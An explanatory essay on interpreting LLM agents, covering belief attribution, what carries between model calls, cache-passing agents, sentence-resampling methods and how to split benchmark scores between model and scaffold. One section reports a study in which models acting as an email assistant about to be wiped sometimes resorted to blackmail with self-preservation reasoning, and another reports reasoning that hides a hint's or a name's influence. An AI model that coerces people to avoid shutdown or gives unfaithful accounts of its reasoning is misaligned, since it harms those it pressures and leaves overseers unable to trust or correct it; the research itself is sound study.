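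The activations over the digits 4417 could meet all three criteria with respect to the text in the notes file, but whether they are accurate about the user's locker depends on the locker. If she changes her lock overnight, the agent's answer becomes false. If an experimenter planted the line, there may be no locker for the activations to be about. The network and its activations are the same in each case, and only the file's history and the state of the world differ.

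*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) makes a stronger version of this point against researchers who look for beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models. These researchers usually start with a list of properties a belief must have, then look for an internal state that fits. On one such list, beliefs are mostly accurate, cohere, appear across subject areas and guide behaviour.

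Friedman and Duede object that states other than belief fit as well. A person can accept something for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer may accept a client's story. Acceptance also guides behaviour, occurs across many subjects and has to be fairly coherent. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance shifts with what is at stake. Telling them apart therefore requires changing the evidence and the stakes and observing what the system does. A probe trained only on sentences labelled "true" or "false" cannot do this. It may not even track truth, because labelling the same sentences by whether experts widely believe them would give nearly the same labels. One set of truth probes, trained only on affirmative statements, failed when other researchers tested it on negated ones.

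Some philosophers answer that internal access makes up for thin behavioural evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that researchers have perfect access to a language model's internals, which nobody has for a human brain. Friedman and Duede doubt that this helps as much as it seems to. Finding out whether a system desires something requires knowing what it pursues when circumstances change, and they suggest that even perfect internal access may be neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing this.

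Their argument challenges explanations that depend on the word "believes", "wants" or "plans", and people explain agents in these words all the time. To claim that the agent believes the code is 4417, a researcher should be able to report what happens when the user mentions that she has had the lock changed, or when a wrong code would set off an alarm. The simplest mechanistic findings, such as that certain heads copy digits from the note to the answer, are unaffected because they hold whatever the digits mean and whatever mental state one attributes to the agent.

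In an agent, the researcher also has to vary the scaffold. If a state guides the answer in the same way whether the locker code came from the notes file, the user or a search tool, there is some reason to call it a belief about the locker. If the state appears only when the digits follow the words "locker code is", it is more likely to be part of a copying routine that depends on how the control code formats its notes.

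## What carries over from one model call to the next

In the locker code example, only the line in the notes file linked the two days. Likewise, within a single task, a call can use what the network worked out in an earlier call only if something outside the network recorded it. This follows from how a language model computes, and it limits what a finding about one call can explain about the next.

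### The only route between two calls

A forward pass uses the weights $W$ and the context $c$ and nothing else, so fixing both fixes the distribution $P(y \mid c, W)$ over the next token $y$. The same holds for a whole call, because the probability of a text $Y$ made of tokens $y_1 \dots y_n$ is a product of such terms:

$$P(Y \mid c, W) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid c, y_1 \dots y_{i-1}, W)$$

Let $s$ be everything outside the network that persists between two consecutive calls: the conversation history, the stored files and the environment.

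1. The control code builds a context from the outside state, $c_1 = B(s_1)$.
2. The network computes activations $a_1$, and the sampling routine draws the text $Y_1$.
3. The control code acts on the text, which changes the outside state to $s_2 = F(s_1, Y_1)$.
4. The control code builds $c_2 = B(s_2)$, and the network starts again.

The activations $a_1$ are not an input to $F$ or to $B$. They can affect the second call only by changing $Y_1$, and through it $s_2$ and $c_2$. Therefore

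$$P(Y_2 \mid c_2, a_1, W) = P(Y_2 \mid c_2, W)$$

Someone who already knows the second context learns nothing more about the second call by inspecting the first one's activations.

If a researcher steers the model during Monday's call but the model still saves "locker code is 4417" and sends the same confirmation, the steering cannot affect Tuesday's answer, however much it changed the activations. Steering that changes even one digit of the saved note can affect that answer. The amount of text a call produces also limits its influence on later calls. If its only output is "yes" or "no", and the control code ignores how long the call took, at most one bit of what the network computed reaches later calls.

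When a probe detects the same plan in the activations of two successive calls, the network may have computed the plan twice rather than retained it, because the two contexts usually share most of their text. A researcher can test this by removing the shared text from the second context and running the probe again.

The derivation assumes that nobody retrains the model between calls, since new weights would be another way for one call to affect the next. It also ignores rounding, which can shift the probabilities slightly when a server batches requests differently.

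Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to single tokens in *State over Tokens*. They write generation as $S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$, where $S_k$ is the token sequence so far, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model and $\oplus$ appends the new token. They compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds while she solves a problem on a whiteboard. In each interval she can read the board and add one word, and she has to work out again anything she didn't write down.

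### Cached keys and values

Some activations can survive from one model call to the next. For every token, an attention head computes a key, which later tokens match against, and a value, which they bring in if the match is good. Recomputing these for the whole context at every step would be slow, so the software stores them in a key-value cache. Many providers keep the cache between calls that begin with the same text.

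Levy and colleagues answer that the network would recompute everything in the cache from the tokens. Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, later text cannot change the keys and values at earlier positions. Deleting the cache therefore slows computation but doesn't change the output distribution.

That is correct for an unmodified cache, but interpretability researchers often modify activations. If a researcher steers the model over the first hundred tokens and then stops, the cache still holds keys and values from the steered passes, and later tokens attend to them. The steering therefore continues to affect the model's computation, even if the text so far is the same as it would have been without steering. With an altered cache $K'$, the distribution is $P(y \mid c, K', W)$, which need not equal $P(y \mid c, W)$.

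Steered activations left in the cache can spoil an experiment, but researchers can also measure their effect. They continue the steered text twice, once with the old cache and once with a cache that the unsteered model rebuilds from the text. Any difference between the two continuations comes from the leftover activations. If the rebuilt run still differs from a run that was never steered, the steered text caused that difference. An agent's control code can switch between these conditions by accident. For example, if it puts the current time on the first line of the context, the server can't reuse the cache, and the altered activations are lost at the next call.

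### Agents that pass hidden states

Some developers deliberately break this rule by passing internal state between agents. *KVMARK* (2026) describes how the sender's activations are lost when agents exchange text, because the receiver tokenises the message and processes it from the first layer. LatentMAS, a system from 2025, transfers the sender's entire key-value cache instead. This works without training when both agents run on the same network, because the cache then fits the receiver's attention layers. Other systems from 2025 transmit hidden states from the last layer.

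*Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a chain of four agents that run on the same model. The first three each take latent reasoning steps, in which the model generates hidden vectors without turning them into tokens. Each adds its keys and values to the cache and passes the whole cache to the next agent. Only the fourth agent writes text, so researchers have no transcript of what the first three worked out.

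Sending a cache sometimes conveys little more than sending text. If the sender processed only ordinary tokens and both agents share one model, handing over the cache is close to pasting the sender's whole context into the receiver's. However, *Agent Primitives* (2026) joins the sender's cache to the cache of the receiver's own system prompt. The model computed the sender's part without the receiver's instructions in context, so running it on the joined text would generally give different activations. If the sender used latent steps or has different weights, the receiver could not recompute the cache from any text in its context.

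For all of these systems, the second call's distribution becomes $P(Y_2 \mid c_2, Z, W)$, where $Z$ is the transferred cache. The derivation still holds if $Z$ is added to the list of things the control code passes on, but a person can no longer read the link between the calls.

*Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the receiver uses the message it gets. It compares the receiver's accuracy with the sender's message for the current question ($A_M$), with a message about an unrelated question ($A_D$), and with no message ($A_R$). The system gain, $A_M - A_R$, is the accuracy the whole arrangement adds, and the pairing gain, $A_M - A_D$, is the accuracy that depends on getting the right message. One of the systems tested, Cache-to-Cache (C2C), uses a trained module to merge the sender's cache into the receiver's.

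| System | Benchmark | System gain (points) | Pairing gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2C | MMLU-Redux | 12.29 | −0.47 |
| C2C | OpenBookQA | 13.40 | 0.00 |
| C2C | ARC-Challenge | 15.44 | 0.42 |
| LatentMAS | ARC-Challenge | 4.86 | 0.60 |
| Draft-KV | MMLU-Redux | 40.59 | 41.64 |

With C2C, a message about the wrong question helped almost exactly as much as one about the right question. The trained module had apparently made the receiver better at multiple-choice questions regardless of what the message said. A more capable sender also helped little. Across senders whose own accuracy differed by 29.85 points, the system's accuracy rose by 3.54 points. These C2C gains are single estimates from one released module, but Wu and colleagues also trained their own versions. In 13 of 20 comparisons, the confidence interval for the gain from matching the message to the question included zero,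 and in the rest the gain was within a few points of zero.

Wu and colleagues' own system, Draft-KV, sends the keys and values that form while the sender drafts an answer. The sender in its table row is much larger than those in the C2C rows, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable, but Draft-KV's gain clearly depends on receiving the right message. It also beat sending the same draft as text in 33 of 35 settings, by 5.85 points on average. This advantage may come from training rather than from extra information in the hidden states, because Wu and colleagues trained the interface for hidden states but gave the text-reading receiver no such training. Tasks in which agents hold different documents provide stronger evidence that a cache can carry content. In *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), a receiver combined the caches of two documents that other agents had encoded separately,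 and answered better than it did with text messages.

Anyone studying such a system should therefore run the swap test before tracing activations from one agent into another. Developers who use a model through a commercial interface usually can't pass activations because it doesn't expose them.

### A universal computer built from a model and a dictionary

A store can greatly expand what a system can compute, even when the network is unchanged. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) gives the most extreme example. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer in which a controller with finitely many states reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other, so it can carry out any algorithm. A deterministic language model with a limited context cannot do this alone,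 because it has finitely many possible inputs and is therefore equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine without a tape.

Schuurmans used Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B without changing its weights and set it to always pick the most likely token. He connected it to a dictionary that stores strings and numbers under names. A short Python loop fetches a prompt from the entry called `op`, fills in its blanks from the dictionary, and sends it to the model. The loop then searches the output for assignments, carries them out, and repeats until `op` contains the word "halt". The Turing machine he simulated, $U_{15,2}$, has 15 states, A to O, and two tape symbols, 0 and 1. The dictionary holds one prompt for each state.

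Suppose the machine is in state A at cell 42, which contains a 0. The rule for this case is to write 0, move right and enter state B.

1. The loop fetches the prompt for A. It opens with worked examples and then gives two possible results, the second of which applies only if the current symbol is 1. The code fills in the symbol, so the condition becomes `0==1`.
2. The model generates `op="%[B]" %[i]="0" i+=1`, the result for a condition that is false.
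3. The code replaces `%[i]` with 42 and writes 0 there. It puts the prompt for B into `op` and raises the position `i` to 43.
4. The loop begins again with the prompt for B.

The work divides as follows.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Model | Judges whether the condition holds and copies out the matching result |
| Prompt program | Contains the machine's rules, with both outcomes of every choice written out |
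| Parsing code | Looks up the current symbol, carries out assignments, adds or subtracts 1 |
| Loop | Starts each call and stops at "halt" |
| Store | Holds the tape, the position and the current prompt, with no limit on size |

The simulated machine has 15 states and two symbols, but state F does the same thing for both symbols, so there are only 29 possible prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 and got the right output each time. This proves the simulation correct for computations of any length, because each output depends only on the prompt. If activations carried over from one call to the next, a correct output for a prompt would not guarantee a correct output when the same prompt came up again.

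Schuurmans's system is computationally universal only because the model and the parsing code, each finite, run in a loop with a dictionary of unlimited size. The system would still be universal if a table of 29 rows replaced the 540-billion-parameter network, but not if the dictionary were limited in size, so the model alone does not account for the universality. Schuurmans kept the parsing code simple enough for a finite automaton to do its work, so that the code could not supply the universality by itself either. The model is still a working part, because it chooses between the two possible results.

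Schuurmans also wrote the prompt program around the weaknesses of this particular model, so it might not work unchanged on another. He reports that the prompts had to be terse, that he never got reliable results from conditions with an "else" branch, and that some other models failed.

Schuurmans later accepted part of the criticism. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) write that external parsers "offload computational responsibility from the language model", which weakens the earlier result. Their new construction has no dictionary or parser. It simulates a Lag system, an old model of computation that reads the first few symbols of a string, appends a result to the end and deletes the first symbol. With a single system prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal Lag system.

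The model still relies on outside code, although the paper calls it unaided. In ordinary generation, each new token goes directly after the context. Here, code has to move a two-symbol window along a string of unlimited length, put the system prompt in front of the window, and append the output to the far end of the string. The string therefore serves as the store. The model does more of the work than before, since it applies thousands of rules instead of choosing between two results supplied by the prompt.

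Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the rules to 1,857 and ran them on a Llama 4 model. They also tested untrained networks with random weights, keeping the weights frozen and training only a codebook that translates each symbol of the Lag system into inputs for the network and translates the outputs back. The random networks applied every rule correctly above a minimum size that depended on the architecture. They conclude that training makes a model easier to program rather than giving it its computational power. If they are right, we can learn almost nothing about a particular trained network from its universality. Universality also can't show which part of an agent caused a particular action, because it concerns what the system could do with a suitable program.

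### Why patching stops at a sampled token

In the Colosseum experiment, each run was a single forward pass. A model that reasons in writing may run thousands of forward passes before it answers, randomly sampling a token after each.

Gradient methods estimate how the output would change if an activation changed very slightly. This shifts the token probabilities slightly, but the sampled token either stays the same or becomes a different one. Always taking the most likely token doesn't solve the problem, because the gradient of the text is then zero where the text stays the same and undefined at the few points where it switches.

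Patching runs into trouble as soon as one token differs. From then on the two runs contain different texts, and position 300 in one may be in the middle of a calculation while position 300 in the other is in a summary. There is no obvious place to copy an activation to. A single run is also only one of many the model could have produced. The probability of a final answer $A$ is a sum over every possible reasoning text $Y$:

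$$P(A \mid c, W) = \sum_{Y} P(A \mid c, Y, W)\, P(Y \mid c, W)$$

An intervention on the activations changes the probabilities of all the texts the model could pass to its next call, and there are far too many to list. Reinforcement learning researchers estimate gradients of sums over such texts by sampling many of them, but the estimates are noisy and take a lot of compute. If a researcher holds the text fixed, the ordinary methods work again, but they miss any effect the intervention would have had by changing the text.

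In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue that the single-pass framework is too fine-grained for models that consume their own output. They treat the sentence as the unit and measure its effect by repeatedly regenerating the rest of the text. This method is sound because, as derived above, the prompt, the weights and the text up to a given sentence fix the distribution of everything that follows, so restarting from that text loses no information.

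### Resampling one sentence at a time

Bogdan and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, which gave them 20 reasoning texts with an average of 144 sentences. For each sentence $S_i$ they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, with a new sentence $T_i$ in its place. Often $T_i$ meant much the same as $S_i$, so they kept only the cases where it did not. The sentence's counterfactual importance is

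$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\, p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A) \,\right]$$

where $A$ is the final answer with the sentence in place and $A'$ the final answer after the replacement. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are the same.

An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. That method ranks sentences that carry out calculations as most important, whereas counterfactual importance gives more weight to sentences that set a plan or express doubt. This is probably because the calculations tend to follow once the model has written a plan, regardless of wording. In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence proposed converting the number to decimal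 first, which sharply raised its chance of reaching the right answer, 19. The older method missed this effect entirely because it made the model answer before it could do the conversion.

They also held the text fixed and intervened inside the network, blocking all attention from later tokens to one sentence and measuring how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. The results correlated positively with the resampling results in 19 of the 20 texts, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures direct effects, while resampling also counts effects that pass through the sentences in between. Blocking attention also puts the network in a condition that never occurs in normal use.

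This evidence comes from only twenty texts that one model wrote on ten problems. Bogdan and colleagues also say that their method does not fully handle cases where any one of several sentences would have been enough to produce the answer.

### Sentences that come back

Deleting a sentence once shows little about its importance if the model writes the same idea again a few sentences later, as it often does. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) kept resampling until the model no longer repeated the idea. They call the number of attempts this takes the sentence's resilience. They measured importance only on continuations in which nothing similar appeared later.

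Macar and colleagues' main case is a fictional company whose email assistant, played by the model, learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe it. Four open models sometimes responded with blackmail. For each model, the researchers took 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Sentences about self-preservation, such as one putting the assistant's survival above ethics, disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them. Removing them changed the outcome very little, with a divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan had more effect.

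Macar and colleagues infer that the self-preservation sentences are mostly rationalisation, but they describe this as a null finding, not as proof that self-preservation plays no part. The experiment's design supports their caution, because the email announcing the wipe stays in the context throughout and the network can respond to it again at every forward pass. Deleting such a sentence shows that it isn't needed to carry a motive forward, but the network could still have the motive and derive it again from the email.

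They also compared ways of inserting a sentence, such as one expressing doubt about the plan. Sentences written by hand or taken from other reasoning texts changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. Sentences that the model produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases removing the behaviour entirely. The next-token distribution depends on the text and not on who wrote it, so an identical handwritten sentence would have had the same effect. The difference must therefore come from the wording and how well the sentence fits what came before.

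The immediate effects differed less. In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences shifted the plan in the nearby text in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 62 to 65 per cent for the other kinds of insertion. The gap was wider for insertions with no local effect, which made up 11 per cent of the resampled sentences and 25 to 28 per cent of the other kinds.

### Text as a carrier and text as a description

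Another experiment by Macar and colleagues works like activation patching, but with sentences in place of activations. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose that answer at least 10 percentage points more often, and for each question they picked a reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each text off after each sentence in turn, placed each truncated text after the same question without the hint, and generated 100 continuations from it.

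Macar and colleagues took text that a model had written after seeing a hint and transplanted it into a second prompt without the hint. The more text they transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint's influence could only have come through the transplanted sentences, although none of them referred to it. They call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. Across their texts, the word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often when the model had seen a hint.

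They found something similar when a model judged the same résumé under different names. Differences in the kinds of sentence used in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the gap between the model's judgements of candidates with stereotypically Black female and white male names, though the reasoning almost never mentioned race or gender. That estimate comes from a regression, not from resampling, and was statistically significant for only five of eight résumés.

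A text can therefore pass on an influence that it doesn't report, and the blackmail experiments suggest that it can also report a reason that has little influence. Levy and colleagues explain how this is possible with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number is a sum of products of the earlier ones:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}$$

A program that has written 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 can use those numbers to compute the next one, 42. It needs all five numbers, but the list doesn't describe how the program multiplies and adds them. Another program might write only every second number and recompute the rest each time. A third might add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and still work correctly, but a reader who took these for the actual values would be wrong.

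Levy and colleagues conclude that researchers should decode written reasoning as the state of a computation instead of reading it as an explanation. Their programs prove that the ordinary meaning of the text can differ from the underlying computation, but don't show how often this happens in a language model. They also note that using words in their ordinary sense may be easiest for a network trained on huge amounts of ordinary language. The hint experiments fit that view fairly well, because a model that hadn't been given the hint could continue the slanted reasoning. This would be surprising if the words were a private code for the hint.

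The control code determines how much of the model's earlier text the next call receives. Some scaffolds keep the model's reasoning in the context, and others delete it and keep only the tool calls and their results. Deleted reasoning can influence later steps only through the actions it led to, so a researcher may read reasoning in a log that the next call never received. If the reasoning is kept, she can have the control code paraphrase each passage before the next call begins. If the agent then behaves differently, the exact wording carried information that a reader would have missed.

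## How much is due to the model and how much to the scaffold

Whether an agent's control code keeps or deletes the model's earlier reasoning can change the agent's score by tens of points. Researchers can measure such effects with a swap test, in which they change the scaffold while keeping the model fixed, then change the model while keeping the scaffold fixed. They need both comparisons because a large effect from changing the scaffold doesn't show that changing the model would have a small one.

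The smallest test that pairs every model with every scaffold uses two of each. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores that fit this design from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), on a benchmark where agents fix software bugs. The two scaffolds are SWE-Agent, which is built for coding, and HAL Generalist, which is general-purpose.

| Model | SWE-Agent | HAL Generalist |
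|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% |
| GPT-5 Medium | 46% | 12% |

If $Y_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ in scaffold $j$, the interaction is

$$(Y_{11} - Y_{12}) - (Y_{21} - Y_{22}) = (68 - 34) - (46 - 12) = 0$$

Moving to the general-purpose scaffold lowers each model's score by 34 points, and replacing Sonnet with GPT-5 lowers the score by 22 points in either scaffold. If GPT-5 had scored 30% in the general-purpose scaffold (an invented number), its score would have dropped by only 16 points. The interaction would then be 34 − 16 = 18 points, and the scaffold's effect would depend on the model.

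The interaction is zero only when measured in points. The same four scores show a clear interaction in ratios, because SWE-Agent doubles Sonnet's score but multiplies GPT-5's by 3.8. Choosing a scale means guessing how the model and the scaffold work together. Points are the natural scale if each solves some tasks on its own. Ratios make more sense if every fix needs the model to find the bug and the scaffold to apply the change correctly, because the two probabilities then multiply.

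These two scaffolds also differ in many ways, so the 34 points can't be credited to any one component. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) notes that extra guidance, more computation, limits on what the agent may do and chances to fix mistakes can all affect success. It recommends stating, for each comparison, what the added support changes, which outcome it affects and what it costs.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a narrower swap that changed only the agent's strategy setting in a customer-service benchmark. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 0.400 to 0.667 across four strategies. But it attempted each of the 15 tasks only once per strategy, so the best and worst strategies differ by four tasks, and some of that difference could be chance.

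### GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds

In September 2026 ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. In this benchmark, an agent plays unfamiliar turn-based games, must discover the rules by playing, and is scored on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

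The Standard harness is the same for every provider's models. It supplies everything needed to solve the games, but the model has to decide what to write down in visible notes for later turns. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. When the conversation gets long, it uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary.

OpenAI had described the problem two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a post about its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that the official harness discarded all private reasoning after each action. Sol could see its past moves and short notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With two settings enabled,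 retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI gives no separate score for either setting, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Astra's two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons before acting. ARC Prize tested every setting in both harnesses (the last column is a subtraction):

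| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The scaffold's effect depends heavily on the effort setting. This is partly a ceiling effect, since a system already scoring 98% has little room to gain from more reasoning. Even so, the 37-point gain from the scaffold applies only to the two best scores.

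Astra's 99.9% score depended on both the model and the harness. The technology site TNW wrongly attributed it to the harness alone in its headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The harness does explain the gap between Astra's two scores, since the weights were the same. But in the Standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%. That gain of 54.9 points is more than the change of harness added at three of the six effort settings. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol reached only 38.3%, so those features don't produce a near-perfect score with every model.

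We still can't calculate the interaction between model and scaffold from these numbers, because OpenAI tested Sol with the new settings on the public games, whereas ARC Prize's scores are for a semi-private set. There is some reason to expect an interaction, because OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept in the conversation, and so hadn't trained them for the conditions in the Standard harness. A model trained without retained reasoning might gain less from keeping it.

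### Six interfaces to the same tools

The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses gave Astra different information. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, tried to hold information and abilities fixed and vary only how the scaffold presents them. The team, from Microsoft Research, Purdue University and the University of Chicago, gave coding agents six sets of tools:

- **BashOnly** offers a command line and nothing else.
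- **Atomic** adds simple tools for searching, viewing, replacing text and creating files.
- **NLSearch** adds a search tool that accepts ordinary English. A second agent running on the same model carries out the search with normal commands.
- **Python** replaces the command line with blocks of Python code.
- **HypoTrack** adds a tool for recording hypotheses about the bug.
- **Scratchpad** adds a tool for writing down thoughts.

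Three models each attempted 65 bug reports ten times with each of the six tool sets, producing 11,700 trajectories. For each model, the proportion of attempts that fixed the bug was broadly similar across the six sets. Xu and colleagues expected this because an agent with a command line can already do nearly everything the other tools allow.

Differences appeared when they measured how reliably an agent repeats a success. If an agent fixes a bug in $c$ of $n$ attempts, the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from those $n$ are all successes is

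$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over the bug reports. With ten attempts and $k = 9$, a bug counts fully if the agent fixes it every time, one tenth if it fails once, and otherwise not at all.

| Model | BashOnly | Atomic | NLSearch | HypoTrack | Scratchpad | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 0.020 | 0.094 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.002 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.266 | 0.280 | 0.235 | 0.265 | 0.249 | 0.249 |
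| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.252 | 0.283 | 0.295 | 0.271 | 0.249 | 0.252 |

Atomic improved consistency for all three models, and most for Qwen, the weakest. Qwen's score rose from 0.020 to 0.094 and Kimi's from 0.266 to 0.280, so the interaction between model and scaffold for this pair is 0.074 − 0.014 = 0.060. Xu and colleagues describe Qwen's gain as a 4.7-fold improvement, but the absolute gain is small, about six reliable fixes instead of about one on 65 bug reports. With 30 attempts per bug, the ratio fell to 3.2. NLSearch helped Sonnet and hurt Kimi, but only by two or three bugs, so that reversal could easily be chance.

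Atomic may have helped Qwen by preventing errors in operating its environment. With only the command line (BashOnly), Qwen made 3.11 such errors per trajectory, compared with 0.35 for Kimi and 0.54 for Sonnet. With Atomic, Qwen's edits that left the program broken fell from 1.64 to 0.19 per trajectory, and its malformed commands fell from 0.96 to 0.01. Kimi and Sonnet rarely made these errors under BashOnly, so they had less to gain. Xu and colleagues offer this as a plausible mechanism but acknowledge that they didn't test the causal link. A test could have control code repair Qwen's malformed commands under BashOnly and measure whether its consistency rises as much as it did with Atomic.

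Other interfaces changed how the agents worked more than how well they performed. With NLSearch, agents found over 11% more of the relevant files but mostly wrote similar fixes. With Python, they needed 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens for similar task performance. Measuring only the share of bugs fixed would miss these differences.

### Percentage shares and Lewontin's objection

It is tempting to summarise such experiments with one percentage for the model and one for the scaffold. The usual method is analysis of variance, which splits the variation in a table of scores into parts. *MedicalHarness* (2026) uses it for medical tasks. In effect, it treats the score of model $m$ in scaffold $h$ on run $s$ as

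$$y_{mhs} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mhs}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's average lies above it, $\beta_h$ is the same for the scaffold, $\gamma_{mh}$ is the interaction and $\varepsilon_{mhs}$ is variation between runs. Squaring each kind of term and adding up over all scores gives the sums of squares $SS_M$, $SS_H$, $SS_{MH}$ and the remainder, which together make up the total $SS_T$. The study defines the "harness share" as $(SS_H + SS_{MH})/SS_T$.

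This definition counts all of the interaction as part of the scaffold's share. A model share of $(SS_M + SS_{MH})/SS_T$ would be just as reasonable, but the two shares could then add up to more than 100%. *MedicalHarness* also reports the interaction separately, which avoids the problem.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin raised a deeper objection in 1974, when researchers were using analysis of variance to divide human traits between genes and environment. He argued that the method describes the differences within one population in one range of environments, and that its percentages change when the range changes, even if every gene works as before. The same problem affects the HAL scores. In that grid, the scaffold accounts for 70% of the variation and the model for 30%. If we replaced HAL Generalist with an invented scaffold in which each model scored four points below its SWE-Agent result,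 the model would account for 97% and the scaffold for 3%, even though Sonnet, GPT-5 and SWE-Agent would be unchanged.

Lewontin also argued that some causes have no separate contributions to measure. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each built. Sonnet's 68% in SWE-Agent is more like the second case, because the agent can't fix any bugs without both the model and the code that carries out its edits.

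Variance shares can still help a team judge whether a leaderboard would look different with other scaffolds, provided those scaffolds were included in the analysis. But the answer depends on the design of the table. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains that when a scaffold appears on only one benchmark, its scores can't show whether it is good in general or merely suits that benchmark. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) calls its own split between model and scaffold "not uniquely determined" because it depends on which factors are allowed to interact. That study fitted eight statistical models and chose among them by how well they predicted data left out of the fitting. This is a sensible way to choose a statistical model, but it doesn't mean the resulting percentages show how much each factor caused.

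### What Shapley values add

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, assign each component a share of the result even when the components interact. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, measured such an interaction between two parts of the scaffold, labelled "skills" and "meta". For Gemini 3.1 Pro, skills alone raised the success rate by 47 points and meta alone by 54, but the two together raised it by only 50, an interaction of −51.

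How much each part deserves depends on which one is added first. If skills come first, they get 47 points and meta gets 3. If meta comes first, it gets 54 and skills get −4. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders, which is 21.5 for skills and 28.5 for meta. For a set $N$ of $n$ components, with $v(S)$ the score of the agent that has only the components in $S$, the general formula is

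$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The values always add up to the difference between the full agent and the agent with no components, so they include all of the interaction. But neither 21.5 nor 28.5 is the effect of any change someone could make to this agent. For the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in the same harness, the interaction was only −9 points and not statistically significant, so even how two scaffold parts combine depends on the model.

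Calculating exact values requires testing every combination of components. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components around an 8-billion-parameter model. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, tool use had a value of +0.177 and planning −0.029, so adding planning lowered accuracy on average. Reflection had a value of +0.065 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with +0.004 on HotpotQA. The best combination on GSM8K used three components and reached an accuracy of 0.430, while all five together reached 0.240. Developers can use results like these to decide which components to remove.

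*AgentSHAP* (2025) estimates tool importance from a sample of tool combinations, because 20 tools have over a million. *Who's the MVP?* (2025) replaces default modules with test versions instead of removing them, so the value it assigns to each test version is relative to the default and would shrink if the default were better.

None of these shares locates a mechanism. The five GSM8K values in *More Is Not Always Better* add up to 0.240, the full agent's accuracy, which implies a score of zero for the agent with no components. The calculation therefore divides the entire score among parts of the scaffold. The language model generated every answer but gets no share because it was present in every configuration.

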